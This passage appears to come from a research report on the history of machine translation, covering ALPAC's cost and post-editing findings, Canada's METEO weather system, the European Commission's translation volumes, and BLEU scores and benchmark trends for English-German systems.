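ALPAC's break-even formula depended heavily on how much longer machine translations took to read. ALPAC used Carroll's finding that reading time doubled, which put the break-even point at 17 readers. With the 27% increase that Orr and Small found for physics, it would have been about 64. The true increase for ordinary reading was probably somewhere between the two. Carroll's raters lacked the context that would have helped them with strange words, while Orr and Small's students spent part of their time thinking about the questions, which would make the difference between versions look smaller.

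### The post-editing trial

ALPAC also tested post-editing, which its definition of machine translation excluded. It sent 23 people two excerpts from the same cybernetics book. Working at home and timing themselves, they translated a 1,135-word excerpt from scratch and corrected a machine translation of a 765-word excerpt. Eleven were contractors for the Joint Publications Research Service, the government's cheap translation bureau. The others were commercial translators, government translators and three language teachers.

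Of the 23 translators, eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one was undecided between "easier" and "the same". The average speed was 8.7 words a minute for both tasks, and ALPAC concluded that post-editing took as long as translation, although Pierce's draft had said it took longer. But a few very fast translators raised the average for translating. The median was 7.6 words a minute for translating and 9.2 for post-editing, and 12 of the 23 were faster at post-editing.

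The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. The slowest translators' gain was 60%, although ALPAC printed 37%, apparently because it divided the increase by the higher speed. ALPAC concluded that post-editing would waste a skilled translator's time but might help a slow one.

This is plausible, but the trial exaggerates the pattern. Anyone who happened to work unusually fast on the first excerpt would be classed as a "fast" translator and would then tend to look slower on the second, whatever the task. Everyone also translated the same excerpt and edited the same other one, so if one was easier, it would skew everyone's comparison. Hutchins calls the study inconclusive and criticizes ALPAC for stressing its negative side. In the main text, ALPAC quoted at length a physicist who had spent as much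 time editing as translating would have taken, but gave only a sentence to the Air Force's own figures, according to which in-house post-editing was faster than in-house translation.

Most of the translators disliked post-editing. They complained of contorted syntax and of having to choose among too many alternatives for a word, though some found the machine helpful with technical terms. But 11 of the 20 who answered said they would post-edit regularly at a lower rate than they earned for translating. Post-editing in 1966 was therefore at best close to break-even for an average translator, before counting the cost of the machine.

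### Cost per thousand words

ALPAC relied largely on a study of the Air Force operation by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little for its cost figures. Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its in-house translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, or $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words. The $36 and $40 figures excluded overhead, so the contractors' advantage was larger than these prices suggest.

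Recomposition, which meant putting together the final pages with their figures and equations, took 40% of the $36, and post-editing took 31%. Even if the machine's output had needed no editing, the cost would still have been about $25, more than the Joint Publications Research Service charged, so better translation alone could not have made the machine the cheaper option. For the translating itself, including typing in the Russian, the machine and its editors cost about $19 per 1,000 words, and the in-house translators about $23. The machine was therefore already slightly cheaper than salaried staff, but not cheaper than specialists working part-time at home.

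Machine translation was also slow. The Air Force took an average of 109 days per document, mostly because of editing, production and queues between the steps. By comparison, the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

ALPAC also said that the cheaper service produced better translations, but its evidence for this was thin. Seven editors ranked five documents from each source by how well they read. The Joint Publications Research Service's five earned 2,350 points and the Air Force's five earned 1,500, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the Air Force's documents was an unedited human draft, which came last by a wide margin. The Air Force's other four, all edited machine translations, averaged 355 points, compared with 470 for the Joint Publications Research Service's five. Each document was also a translation of a different text, so the rankings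 may partly reflect how well the Russian originals were written.

### Was more translation needed?

ALPAC found little unmet demand for translations, which made a cheaper or faster method less valuable. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation. No intelligence organization had asked the committee for more money for human translators, and some people told it that analysts already had as many translations as they could read.

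A translation could have few readers. One Russian journal that the National Science Foundation paid to translate from cover to cover had a circulation of 200, which ALPAC considered close to individual service. ALPAC also thought that much of the material being translated wasn't worth translating. When American referees assessed 41 articles from a Soviet biophysics journal, they judged only 23% acceptable for the equivalent American journal. English was already the main language of science. ALPAC noted that a scientist could learn to read Russian in his or her own field in 200 hours or less, so heavy users of translations might do better to take a course.

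This argument is convincing for translation at 1966 prices and delays, but it is a weaker guide to how people would use free, instant translation. ALPAC had some evidence on this from a program in which Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia translated scientific literature for US agencies. The US government paid for the work with foreign currency that it couldn't spend elsewhere. Demand was five times what the program could supply, but ALPAC dismissed this because it considered demand for almost any free commodity "insatiable". That was a good reason not to hire more translators, but demand at a price of zero is what matters for gisting. A Defense Department research organization also told the committee that slow responses to its special requests were hampering its work.

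### Praise for machine aids

ALPAC was much more enthusiastic about computers that helped translators without translating for them. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a translator underlined difficult technical terms in an English text, and a computer printed their German equivalents in the order they occurred. The agency tested these text-related glossaries with four translators, each of whom worked on one text with a glossary and another with ordinary dictionaries. They took 66% longer on average without the glossary, and made a third fewer errors when they had it.

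The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg had a similar system, which searched for the stored sentences closest to the one causing trouble and printed them with the term in context. Each query enlarged the store, so the system became more useful over time. A translation memory works on much the same principle.

The committee estimated that a hypothetical agency could translate 11 million Russian words a year for $310,000 with computer aids for its translators, compared with $400,000 with post-edited machine translation. It rated the quality "excellent" with the aids and "fair" with post-editing. It admitted it didn't know what the aids cost, and it assumed they would save half of the translators' time, although the Mannheim result implies a saving of 40%. ALPAC therefore held this evidence to a lower standard than the evidence for post-editing. But it was right that computers could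 help translators well before they could produce decent sentences.

### Hutchins's assessment

Hutchins faults ALPAC mainly for its narrow scope. It considered only translation from Russian into English for US government and military readers, and ignored the needs of commerce and industry in an increasingly international economy. This weakens its argument about demand most. The Coal and Steel Community had four official languages, and therefore twelve translation directions, so learning Russian would not have met its staff's needs. ALPAC admired the Community's glossaries but did not consider whether its need for translation was different.

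Hutchins considers it a major flaw that ALPAC printed its four sample translations next to sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and invited readers to notice that the older sentences were more readable. Two of the four systems were still experimental, and none had its dictionary updated for the text, whereas the 1954 program had been built for exactly the kind of sentence it was shown translating. The comparison is good evidence that the demonstration had given sponsors the wrong idea, which was also part of ALPAC's point, but not that the technology had got worse.

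Hutchins also disputes the statement that the government had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects. The total included $59,000 for ALPAC itself and more than $1.3 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that people at the time did not regard as directly related to machine translation. Much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment. Hutchins puts spending on actual US machine translation research nearer to $12–13 million.

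Yet Hutchins agrees with ALPAC's main finding, that the quality was undoubtedly poor and did not seem to justify so much money. He also thinks the committee was right to call for translators' aids and more basic research. Some researchers thought much the same at the time. Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT, told Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without post-editing and was probably uneconomical with it. Yngve was also convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible one day, though nobody could say when. ALPAC accepted that it might arrive "suddenly or at least quickly", but considered this very unlikely.

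### What happened to the money

ALPAC recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, and separately pay for practical improvements such as better ways to evaluate translations and speed up human translators. Some people feared that agencies would read the report as a reason to cut all support. Pierce therefore added a statement asking for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, and the National Academy of Sciences printed it at the front of the report in November 1966.

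According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced many other scientists that the field was hopeless. But funding had begun to decline before ALPAC reported. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's received no money after 1963. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. Its spending rose to $2 million in 1964, the year its own system became fully operational, then fell to $680,000 in 1965. ALPAC seems to have turned the decline into a collapse. This partly explains why American progress was slow over the next two decades, so that progress is a poor measure of how fast the technology could have improved.

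Some work continued after the report. Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and researchers in Europe and Japan continued to make progress. The Georgetown system stayed in use at the two nuclear research centers whose scientists later said in a survey that they would recommend it. *Optimization of Russian-English Machine Translation System* (Toma, Kozlik and Perwin, 1972) describes a year's work for the Air Force on SYSTRAN, a system for translating Russian scientific and technical literature. The program that had written "meeth" for "mice" was presumably one of SYSTRAN's forerunners.

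## Records of two institutions: Canadian weather bulletins and the European Commission

Eleven years after the ALPAC report, the Canadian government began broadcasting machine-translated weather forecasts without human correction. At about the same time, the European Commission, the EU's executive, bought a general-purpose translation system. Few of its staff used the system for the first decade, but thousands did soon afterwards. Both institutions counted what their machines translated, and their records of use are among the longest available.

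### Why weather bulletins suited a machine

Canada's federal Translation Bureau had to turn English forecasts into French within 30 minutes. Kittredge's *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* describes a translator watching a teletype, picking the forecasts out of other weather data and typing a French version for an operator to send back. The texts were so repetitive that translators got bored and made mistakes. Thouin's *The METEO System* (1982) reports that few stayed longer than six months. One translator suggested that a computer might do the job, and in 1975 the Bureau hired TAUM, a research group at the University of Montreal. TAUM already had an experimental English-French system, but its grammar was too big for any computer's working memory. The much smaller weather system, METEO, went into daily use on May 25, 1977, and covered the whole country from June 1978.

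METEO was a rule-based system for the very restricted English of weather forecasts, which have no tensed verbs. Nearly all forecast sentences belong to one of five types, such as those giving wind speeds or temperatures. A sentence about conditions in the sky has up to four parts, usually in the same order: the condition, how it will change, the place and the time. Only the condition is required. In "Fog along the coast this evening", METEO would look up "fog", identify it as an atmospheric condition, attach the place and time to it, and generate French from the result. In *From the Real World to Real Words*, Langlais, Leplus and colleagues (2005) found only about 10,000 different words in more than four million sentences from 2002 and 2003. In a separate sample, 87% of the sentences had already appeared in the main collection when days, months and telephone numbers were treated as interchangeable.

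The narrow grammar also made failures easy to detect. If a word was missing from the dictionary or no rule fitted the sentence, METEO sent the English sentence to a translator's screen. The translator typed the French, and the program put it in the right place in the bulletin. Most rejected sentences had faulty punctuation or formatting, and many others contained an unknown word. The rarest failures came from unusual grammar, for instance when a forecaster abandoned the telegraphic style to tell people near Winnipeg to watch for severe weather. Kittredge estimated that such text made up under 1% of the total and thought it more efficient to have a person translate it.

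People therefore dealt only with the doubtful sentences. This has proved hard to arrange with modern systems, but it was easier for METEO's designers because they could treat any sentence outside a small grammar as doubtful.

### How much METEO translated

According to Thouin, the weather translators were responsible for 18,000 words a day, of which about 11,000 went to METEO. The rest were texts it was not built for, such as ice warnings and general synopses. METEO translated about 80% of the words it received without human help, or about half of the office's total. At that rate, it would receive 4.0 million words a year and translate 3.2 million of them, which is within Thouin's annual figure of 3 to 3.5 million.

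Isabelle and Bourbeau, in *TAUM-AVIATION*, give a workload of 8.5 million words a year, citing a 1984 source. That is about 23,300 words a day, more than Thouin counted for the whole office. Growth is the simplest explanation, but the reported figures don't rise steadily. Kittredge put a typical day at 30,000 words in about 1980, Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, gave just over 11,000 a day in February 1984, and Langlais and colleagues report up to 45,000 a day for the versions in use from 1984. Some of these writers may have repeated old numbers or counted different things. Adding the French words to the English ones, for example, would turn 4 million into more than 8 million.

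The 80% is the share of text that METEO accepted, not the share it translated correctly. At first nobody revised the accepted sentences, apart from occasional spot checks, and Thouin thought translators ought to be able to reread them. By 1985 translators were revising the output. That year, according to Langlais and colleagues, Macklovitch compared the machine's version of 1,257 sentences from a 24-hour period with the final version. The two differed in 11% of cases, excluding errors caused by typing mistakes or omissions in the English. Some of the changes were probably matters of taste. When Langlais and colleagues sampled sentences in which their own system differed from the published French, people found 77% of the system's translations acceptable.

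So about nine sentences in ten were good enough to publish. In Infante's model, that justifies publishing without checking only if an error costs less than about $14.50, compared with the $50 assumed for a book. This is only a rough guide because the model uses book prices, but an error in a forecast that will be replaced six hours later surely costs little. The Bureau nevertheless chose to revise the translations. Chandioux and Grimaila, whose company maintained METEO, still mention Bureau employees responsible for post-editing its output in *"Specialized" Machine Translation* (1996). METEO's reputation as a system that nobody needed to check therefore fits its first years better than its later ones.

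METEO was useful. The Bureau extended its French forecasts across Canada without hiring anyone, and by 1982 all but one of the weather translators had been there for at least two or three years. Computing cost three or four Canadian cents a word. But the 3 to 3.5 million words METEO translated were little more than 1% of the 276 million the Bureau translated in 1981–82.

Weather alerts took much longer to automate. METEO couldn't handle them, and people were still translating them in 2005. According to Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024), the Bureau was using machine translation for the first draft by 2024, but translators on duty day and night corrected each one. They had two minutes or less for 90% of the most urgent jobs. The weather service issued about 39,300 alerts and bulletins in 2022–23, containing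 2.15 million words, and was looking for a system that could translate them without human help. This order fits the gradual hypothesis, which predicts that people will stop checking translations where errors do little harm long before they stop checking those where errors do serious harm. But alerts also use freer language than forecasts, so they would have been automated later even if mistakes in them had been no more harmful.

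### Why the aircraft manuals failed

In 1976 the Translation Bureau asked TAUM for a system to translate the maintenance manuals of a new patrol aircraft, the CP-140. The manuals reportedly contained some 90 million words, and the estimate was that four specialists would need ten years to translate them, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete. Even this was optimistic, since at 2,000 words a day, which Chandioux and Grimaila give as a professional's normal output, four people would need about 50 years.

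The new system, TAUM-AVIATION, used much the same approach as METEO on far harder text. A mechanic knows that a typical instruction, "Remove fitting and drain plug", means removing two parts, but grammatically it could also mean removing the fitting and then draining the plug. To prevent the second reading, the dictionary entry for the verb "drain" had to specify that tanks can be drained but plugs can't. The manuals also string nouns together, as in "wing fold logic tree diagram", and the program had to work out which noun modified which. French has several words for "valve", depending on the type. If one sentence named a bypass valve and the next began "This valve", the program couldn't choose the right word, because it translated each sentence separately.

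In March 1980 an independent evaluator tested the system on 14,000 words, mostly from hydraulics manuals. Revisers rated the translations it produced at about 80% of the level of human ones. Like METEO, the system produced nothing when its analysis failed, which happened with a third of the sentences, titles and table entries. Revisers had to translate these themselves, and the finished text cost 18.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation and revision.

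The evaluator expected that gap of 3.8 cents to shrink in regular use. Macklovitch considers the dictionary the fatal problem. One person could add about 450 terms a year, at about $49 each. At that rate, 10,000 terms would take 22 person-years and cost $490,000. Kittredge notes that a technical field may use tens of thousands. The system would also have needed five to six million words a year to cover the cost of its eight-person operating team, and the Bureau didn't regularly translate that much about hydraulics or related subjects. The Bureau dropped the project in September 1981, after spending more than $2.7 million on machine translation since 1976. TAUM had no other funding and disbanded.

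METEO and TAUM-AVIATION differed more in economics than in performance. METEO rejected a fifth of its input and TAUM-AVIATION a third. But METEO needed only a small dictionary, which repaid its cost because the weather office produced nearly identical sentences every day. TAUM-AVIATION needed thousands of new terms for the manuals of each new aircraft system, and those terms might be useful only once.

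The Bureau also tested three cheaper general-purpose commercial products, ALPS, SYSTRAN II and Weidner, on 6,300 words. New dictionary entries cost much less, and machine translation plus revision cost less than human translation. But the revisers said the output was arduous to revise, often found it easier to translate from the original, and refused to rank the three versions for technical accuracy. The Bureau's advisers did not recommend any of the products without larger trials.

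Even US weather forecasts needed a new version of the system, because American forecasters wrote differently from Canadian ones. Chandioux and Grimaila's company built one for the US National Weather Service for the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. It translated 306,000 words over the Games with a reported 93.2% success rate, and three bilingual meteorologists corrected the rest. The company had also built systems for Canadian trademark descriptions and for one insurance company's documents. Machine translation of this kind could spread to only one type of text at a time, and each type meant paying for a new system.

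### The Commission's page counts

In 1976 the European Commission acquired rights to Systran, a rule-based system meant for any subject rather than only weather, and adapted it to its own documents. Ian Pigott, a Commission translator who worked on Systran from the start, remembered that an early test translated "on the other hand" into French as a hand with fingers. Pigott (1993), in *SYSTRAN Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992*, also recalls that the five other translators on the original team all returned to their normal work after two months because they saw little future in Systran.

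The table gives the number of pages that the Commission's systems translated. The figures for 1981 and 1982 come from Pigott's 1983 paper. Where years are missing, the growth rate is the yearly average since the previous row.

| Year | Pages | System | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1,250 | Systran, rule-based | – |
| 1982 | 3,150 | Systran | +152% |
| 1988 | 4,000 | Systran | +4% |
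| 1994 | 140,000 | Systran | +81% |
| 2000 | 546,248 | Systran | +25% |
| 2017 | 19 million | eTranslation, neural | +23% |
| 2018 | 41 million | eTranslation | +116% |
| 2019 | 95 million | eTranslation | +132% |
| 2020 | 70 million | eTranslation | −26% |
| 2021 | 205 million | eTranslation | +193% |
| 2022 | 176 million | eTranslation | −14% |
| 2023 | 197 million | eTranslation | +12% |
| 2024 | 764 million | eTranslation | +288% |
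| 2025 | 890 million | eTranslation | +16% |

### The rise from 1988 to 1994

Use rose 35-fold in these six years, although the Commission kept the same rule-based system. In *The Use of Machine Translation in the Commission*, Senez attributes the rise to promotion and easier access. In 1991 a panel of outside experts found that Systran met a real need but was not very well known, so the Translation Service printed a brochure, visited departments and set up a help desk. Officials had previously had no direct connection to the system, but reliable email let them get a translation back in minutes, free of charge.

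Quality was improving too, as linguists enlarged the dictionaries and added languages. The Commission had started work on three language pairs by 1978 and offered 16 to all its officials by the time Senez wrote. But Pigott thought evaluations in 1978 and 1979, more than ten years before Systran came into general use, had already left no doubt about its progress. Pigott and Senez both worked on the service and had reason to think well of it, but their accounts explain the figures better than a sudden gain in quality would, because Senez still advised users not to expect too much. For many short, urgent documents, the output had probably been good enough for years before most officials could easily get it.

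The rise to 1994 is also the clearest break in the record. By AI Impacts' method, assuming exponential growth, it was 83 years ahead of the 1982–88 trend, but only 15 years ahead if the trend starts in 1981. Because the result depends so much on one early year, the break isn't robust in AI Impacts' sense.

The European Commission's use of machine translation grew over about a decade. Volume was about 2,000 pages a month at the start of the 1990s, according to *EC SYSTRAN* (Petrits, 2001). Pigott reported almost 1,500 texts a month in May 1993, averaging six pages each, or almost 9,000 pages in total. He expected this to double within six months, but the 1994 average was just under 12,000 pages a month. Senez reported more than 18,000 soon afterwards, and by 2001 the volume was between 45,000 and 50,000.

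### Who used Systran, and for what

Senez's survey found about 2,500 users, 80% of them outside the Translation Service. About 700 used Systran regularly (at least five times a month). They mostly sent letters, minutes and memos of two or three pages. Officials used it to translate documents into their own language, or to write in a language they knew less well by drafting in their mother tongue and correcting the translation. Few used it to get the gist of a document, partly because few of the less widely known languages were available as source languages and because paper documents were hard to scan.

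About 90% of users corrected the output or had a colleague do it. To Senez's surprise, most of the texts they corrected were going to readers outside their own department or the Commission. The system inserted a warning every 300 words or so that the text was raw machine translation, in case somebody forwarded it unread. Freelance translators offered quick corrections for officials who had no colleague to help. The Commission reserved laws and publications for its professional translators.

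By 2000 translators themselves accounted for 44% of the pages that the Commission submitted for machine translation, or about 185,000. Spanish translators were particularly keen. French and Spanish are closely related, and Systran's developers had acted on the translators' complaints, so the output was better and more colleagues tried it. One translator's section put virtually all its French texts through Systran. Systran had no version for Danish, Swedish or Finnish.

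Petrits, Braun-Chen and colleagues (2001) report in *The Commission's MT System* that translators who regularly used the system saved up to a third of their time in a series of practical experiments. This is a best case, because the saving depended on the right languages, subject and type of text, and translators who had found Systran unhelpful would not have been regular users. Petrits and colleagues also warn that a translator's first attempts with the system would probably take longer than translating from scratch. A few years earlier, Senez had called it "notoriously difficult" to show that machine translation made in-house translators faster.

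Commission officials had lower standards. In a 1996 survey, 95% of respondents called Systran useful to have available, though they disliked correcting its output. Petrits and colleagues cautioned against treating growth in use as a measure of satisfaction with the translations. The growth mainly reflected how much text people needed to understand or produce in a hurry.

### The gap between 2000 and 2017

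The Commission built its own statistical system, MT@EC, in the early 2010s and trained it on Euramis, a shared database of translations by the EU institutions. A neural system, eTranslation, followed in 2017. The Commission's history of these services gives no page counts between 2000 and 2017. It dates the rule-based system to 1976–1998, but Petrits and colleagues described that system as still in daily use in 2001. The 1998 date may refer to the year the Translation Service took over responsibility for the system from the research budget.

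The missing years include the whole period of the statistical system. Use grew by an average of 23% a year between 2000 and 2017, close to the 25% between 1994 and 2000. At the earlier rate, the Commission would have translated about 26 million pages in 2017, the first year of the neural system, compared with the 19 million it did translate. However, use could have climbed steadily or stagnated for a decade and then jumped, and the figures for 2000 and 2017 would be the same either way.

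### What drove eTranslation's jumps

Growth was faster after 2017, averaging 62% a year up to 2025. This is consistent with better translations attracting more use, but the yearly changes don't look much like a response to quality. Volume fell by a quarter in 2020 and by a seventh in 2022, though there is no reason to think the translations had got worse. It nearly tripled in 2021 and nearly quadrupled in 2024.

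The European Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) gives the yearly totals but does not explain these jumps. The Commission launched a speech-to-text tool in 2021 and tools that summarize documents, draft briefings and draft replies in 2024. These tools could have added pages if they use eTranslation, but the increase in 2024 alone was 567 million pages. That equals more than 4,500 pages for each of the 124,999 registered users outside the EU institutions reported in the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2024). Outside users include public administrations, universities, small businesses, charities and applicants for EU jobs.

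Bulk use by software is a more likely explanation. Organizations can connect websites and other computer systems directly to eTranslation, which can process whole collections of documents without anybody choosing them one by one. Volume averaged just over two million pages a day in 2024 but peaked at seven million in a day, nearly 13 times what Systran translated in all of 2000. A few large connections could produce such peaks and also explain why volume fell in some years, but without a breakdown by user, this is an inference.

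The timing is also evidence against a sudden gain in quality as the cause of the 2024 jump. The Commission dates an AI enhancement with "dramatic improvements in translation quality" to 2025, when volume grew by only 16%. The 2024 jump was about two and a half years ahead of the exponential trend of 2017–2023. It was 18 years ahead of a straight-line trend, but a straight line is a poor fit for a series that had grown tenfold in six years.

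Comparisons over the whole period are even less exact. Systran served EU staff and some national authorities in 18 language pairs, while eTranslation offered 992 in 2024, enough to translate between any two of 32 languages in either direction. Average volume per pair rose about 25-fold between 2000 and 2024, compared with 1,400-fold for the total. The definition of a page may also have changed. For instance, a ten-page document translated into 23 languages could count as 10 pages or 230.

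### Human translation at the Commission

In 1994 the Commission's translators produced more than a million pages, at least seven times as many as Systran. In 2025 its translation department, now called DG Translation, produced 2,499,000, while eTranslation processed 356 times as many. The department's own output more than doubled over the period, so machine translation didn't replace it. Most of the pages eTranslation processed were probably ones the Commission would never have paid a person to translate.

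Staffing changed much less. The Translation Service had some 1,300 translators and terminologists in 2001. DG Translation had 1,895 staff in 2025, and 68% of them, about 1,290, were language experts, which may be a slightly broader category. Pages per specialist rose from roughly 800 a year to 1,900. Part of this increase may come from freelancers, who did 30% of the work in 2024. Without their pages, the 2024 figure was about 1,200 per specialist. Translators also had far larger translation memories by then, and the number of official languages had grown from 11 to 24, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from machine translation.

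Total staff fell from 1,944 in 2024 to 1,895 in 2025, while output rose by 7%. Lawmaking accounted for 56% of the department's pages in 2024. National courts have to apply these texts in every official language, so errors in them are among the most serious translation errors. Machine translation remains optional for the Commission's own translators.

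## Automatic quality scores since 2002

Automatic scores measure translation quality more directly than the European Commission's page counts, which also depended on many other things. Researchers run a system on sentences that people have already translated, and a program compares the system's translations with the human ones. For most of the period since 2002, the main score has been BLEU, which was devised at IBM. The US standards institute made BLEU the official metric of its 2006 evaluation, but cautioned that no single metric reflected every aspect of performance (NIST, 2006). A later review of 769 research papers from 2010 to 2020, described by the trade publication Slator, criticized the field for preferring BLEU to all other automatic metrics.

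### How to calculate BLEU

BLEU measures how many of the short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in a reference translation. For example, if the reference is "the minister will visit the new hospital on Monday" and the output is "the minister visits the new hospital the Monday", three of the output's seven two-word sequences occur in the reference ("the minister", "the new" and "new hospital").

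BLEU first compares single words. Of the eight words in the output, "minister", "new", "hospital" and "Monday" each match, but "visits" doesn't match "visit". The other three words are all "the", which appears only twice in the reference, so BLEU counts two matches. Without this limit, called clipping, an output containing only the word "the" would have a perfect match rate. Six of the eight words match in total, so p₁ = 0.75.

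Three of the output's seven two-word sequences match ("the minister", "the new" and "new hospital"), so p₂ = 3/7 = 0.43. BLEU combines the two rates with a geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.75 × 0.43, or 0.57.

These rates cover only the words the machine produced, so a system could do well by leaving out everything difficult. The output "the minister" would match perfectly. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is greater than *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. In the example, BP is e^(1 − 9/8) = 0.88, and the final score is 0.57 × 0.88 = 0.50, which researchers usually write as 50. "The minister" would score 3.

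The standard version uses sequences of up to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The example scores zero by this formula because none of its four-word sequences match. Researchers avoid this by adding up the matches over a whole test set, typically a few thousand sentences, before calculating the rates.

### Errors that barely change the score

Suppose the reference for a sentence in a medicine leaflet is "patients with kidney disease should never take this medicine together with alcohol or other painkillers". One system writes "always" instead of "never". Another writes "medication" instead of "medicine". Each sentence matches the reference in 14 of 15 single words, 12 of 14 two-word sequences, 10 of 13 three-word sequences and 8 of 12 four-word sequences, so both score 80. A third system writes "if you have kidney disease do not drink alcohol or use another painkiller while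 on this drug". This is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

In a test set of 3,000 sentences, the wrong "always" would lower the BLEU score by about a hundredth of a point. BLEU is still useful for comparing whole systems, because a system that gets more words wrong usually makes more serious mistakes too. But a publisher can't use it to estimate how often a dangerous sentence will get through.

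BLEU can give a correct translation the same score as a wrong one. Sennrich (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives an example in which the English was "The indoor temperature is very pleasant" and the German reference used the word "Raumklima" (indoor climate). One early neural system replaced the unfamiliar word with a placeholder for "unknown", and a second wrote "Innenpool" (indoor pool). A third, which could build rare words from smaller pieces, correctly wrote "Innentemperatur" (indoor temperature). All three get the same BLEU score because none used "Raumklima" and the rest of the sentence was the same. Sennrich remarks that systems with a fixed list of whole words get 95% of the way there if one cares only about automatic metrics.

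### English to German on one test set

To compare years fairly, researchers have to score every system on the same sentences. The University of Edinburgh did this for its English-German systems, using the news articles from WMT's 2013 competition. The table combines the scores from Sennrich's *Neural Machine Translation* (2016) with the 2017 score from the later slides.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
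|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| 2017 | – | – | 26.0 |

Syntax-based systems are statistical systems that learn how grammatical structures, as well as words, correspond between languages. The 2015 neural system came from the University of Montreal, and the others came from Edinburgh.

The neural system started below both older types and overtook them within a year, though the 18.9 probably understates its starting point. Koehn (2015), in *Machine Translation*, reports that on the 2015 competition's own English-to-German test set, Montreal scored 22.4 with one network and 24.9 with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. The best statistical system scored 24.0, so neural translation was already competitive for this language pair. It was also level with the best statistical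 system from English to Czech, but six points behind from Finnish to English.

The statistical systems were also partly neural by then, and the neural components accounted for part of the last big improvement in statistical translation before fully neural systems replaced it. Edinburgh's syntax-based entry for 2015 scored 22.6 without neural components and 24.0 with them, though Koehn cautions that the two versions also differed in other ways.

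A second series uses WMT's 2014 test set. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists a phrase-based system at 20.7 and early neural systems at 16.5 and 16.9. A later neural system with more layers reached 20.6, and Google's own reached 24.6, or 26.3 when several models were combined. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network that relies on attention instead of reading a sentence word by word. It scored 28.4. Later variants scored between 29.5 and 30.1, according to HyperAI's list of published results, *Machine Translation On Wmt2014 English German*.

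Several improvements contributed to the rise. In Sennrich's experiments, the best statistical system scored 24.4. A neural network that used whole words scored 22.0, and one that built words from pieces scored 22.8. An ensemble of four networks scored 23.6, still slightly below the statistical system. Adding back-translation, in which a machine translates ordinary German text into English to create more training examples, raised the ensemble's score to 26.5.

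The amount of training data also mattered. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared English-Spanish systems trained on different amounts of text. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system moved ahead at about 15 million words and reached 31.1 at 386 million, compared with 28.6 for the phrase-based one. A language with few existing translations would therefore have gained nothing at first from switching to neural systems, even while German was gaining several points.

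### Comparisons that do not work

Scores on different test sets can't be compared. In 2016, Edinburgh's phrase-based systems scored 21.5 on the 2013 articles and 28.4 on the 2016 articles. That 6.9-point difference is larger than the rise from 2013 to 2017 in the table above. The original language of the articles also affects the score. In 2008, Edinburgh's systems averaged 8.8 on news first written in Hungarian and 18.6 on news first written in French.

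Changing the test set can make scores jump even when the system has not improved. Koehn gives yearly scores of 20.1, 20.1 and 22.8 for Edinburgh's phrase-based English-German system, apparently each from that year's own test. These look like no progress followed by a large improvement in 2015. On the fixed test set, the same line of systems gained 0.6 points and then lost 0.1.

The widely quoted long-run figures have this problem. AI Index (2018), a yearly report on progress in AI, says that the English-German score was 3.5 times its 2008 level, but warns that the test sets changed every year. Its chart shows a fall in 2017, although Edinburgh's neural system improved by 1.3 points on the fixed set that year. The previous edition had a similar dip, and Mother Jones quotes that edition's authors as saying that a real decline was unlikely. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine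 Translation Affect International Trade?*, write that the best English-German score at WMT rose from 15.7 to 28.3, but give no years or test sets. Edinburgh's neural system had scored 34.2 on the 2016 test, so 28.3 can't be the best score across all tests up to then. Some of the 12.6-point rise is surely real, but it can't be used to measure a trend.

Differences in scoring cause smaller errors. Scoring programs differ in whether they count "state-of-the-art" as one word or several, and in whether capital letters have to match. These differences can change a score by a point or more, as much as the statistical systems gained in a typical year. Comparing one paper's ensemble with another's single network is also misleading. Edinburgh's 2016 system scored 31.6 with one network and 33.1 with an ensemble.

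Once a fixed test set is public, researchers can adjust their systems to it. Google, for example, included the 2013 articles in its development set, the sentences it used to choose its settings, so it reported results on the 2014 articles. NIST (2008) was stricter. It gave some teams a "progress" test set to translate without seeing the reference translations, had them delete every related file afterwards, and planned to reuse the set in later years.

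### Was 2016 a discontinuity?

How far the neural system jumped ahead of the trend depends on which earlier trend one extends. Edinburgh's phrase-based systems gained 0.25 points a year between 2013 and 2015. The neural system scored 24.7 in 2016, 3.9 points above the 2015 phrase-based score. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken almost 16 years. AI Impacts' method subtracts the one year it actually took, and so would count this as a discontinuity of about 15 years.

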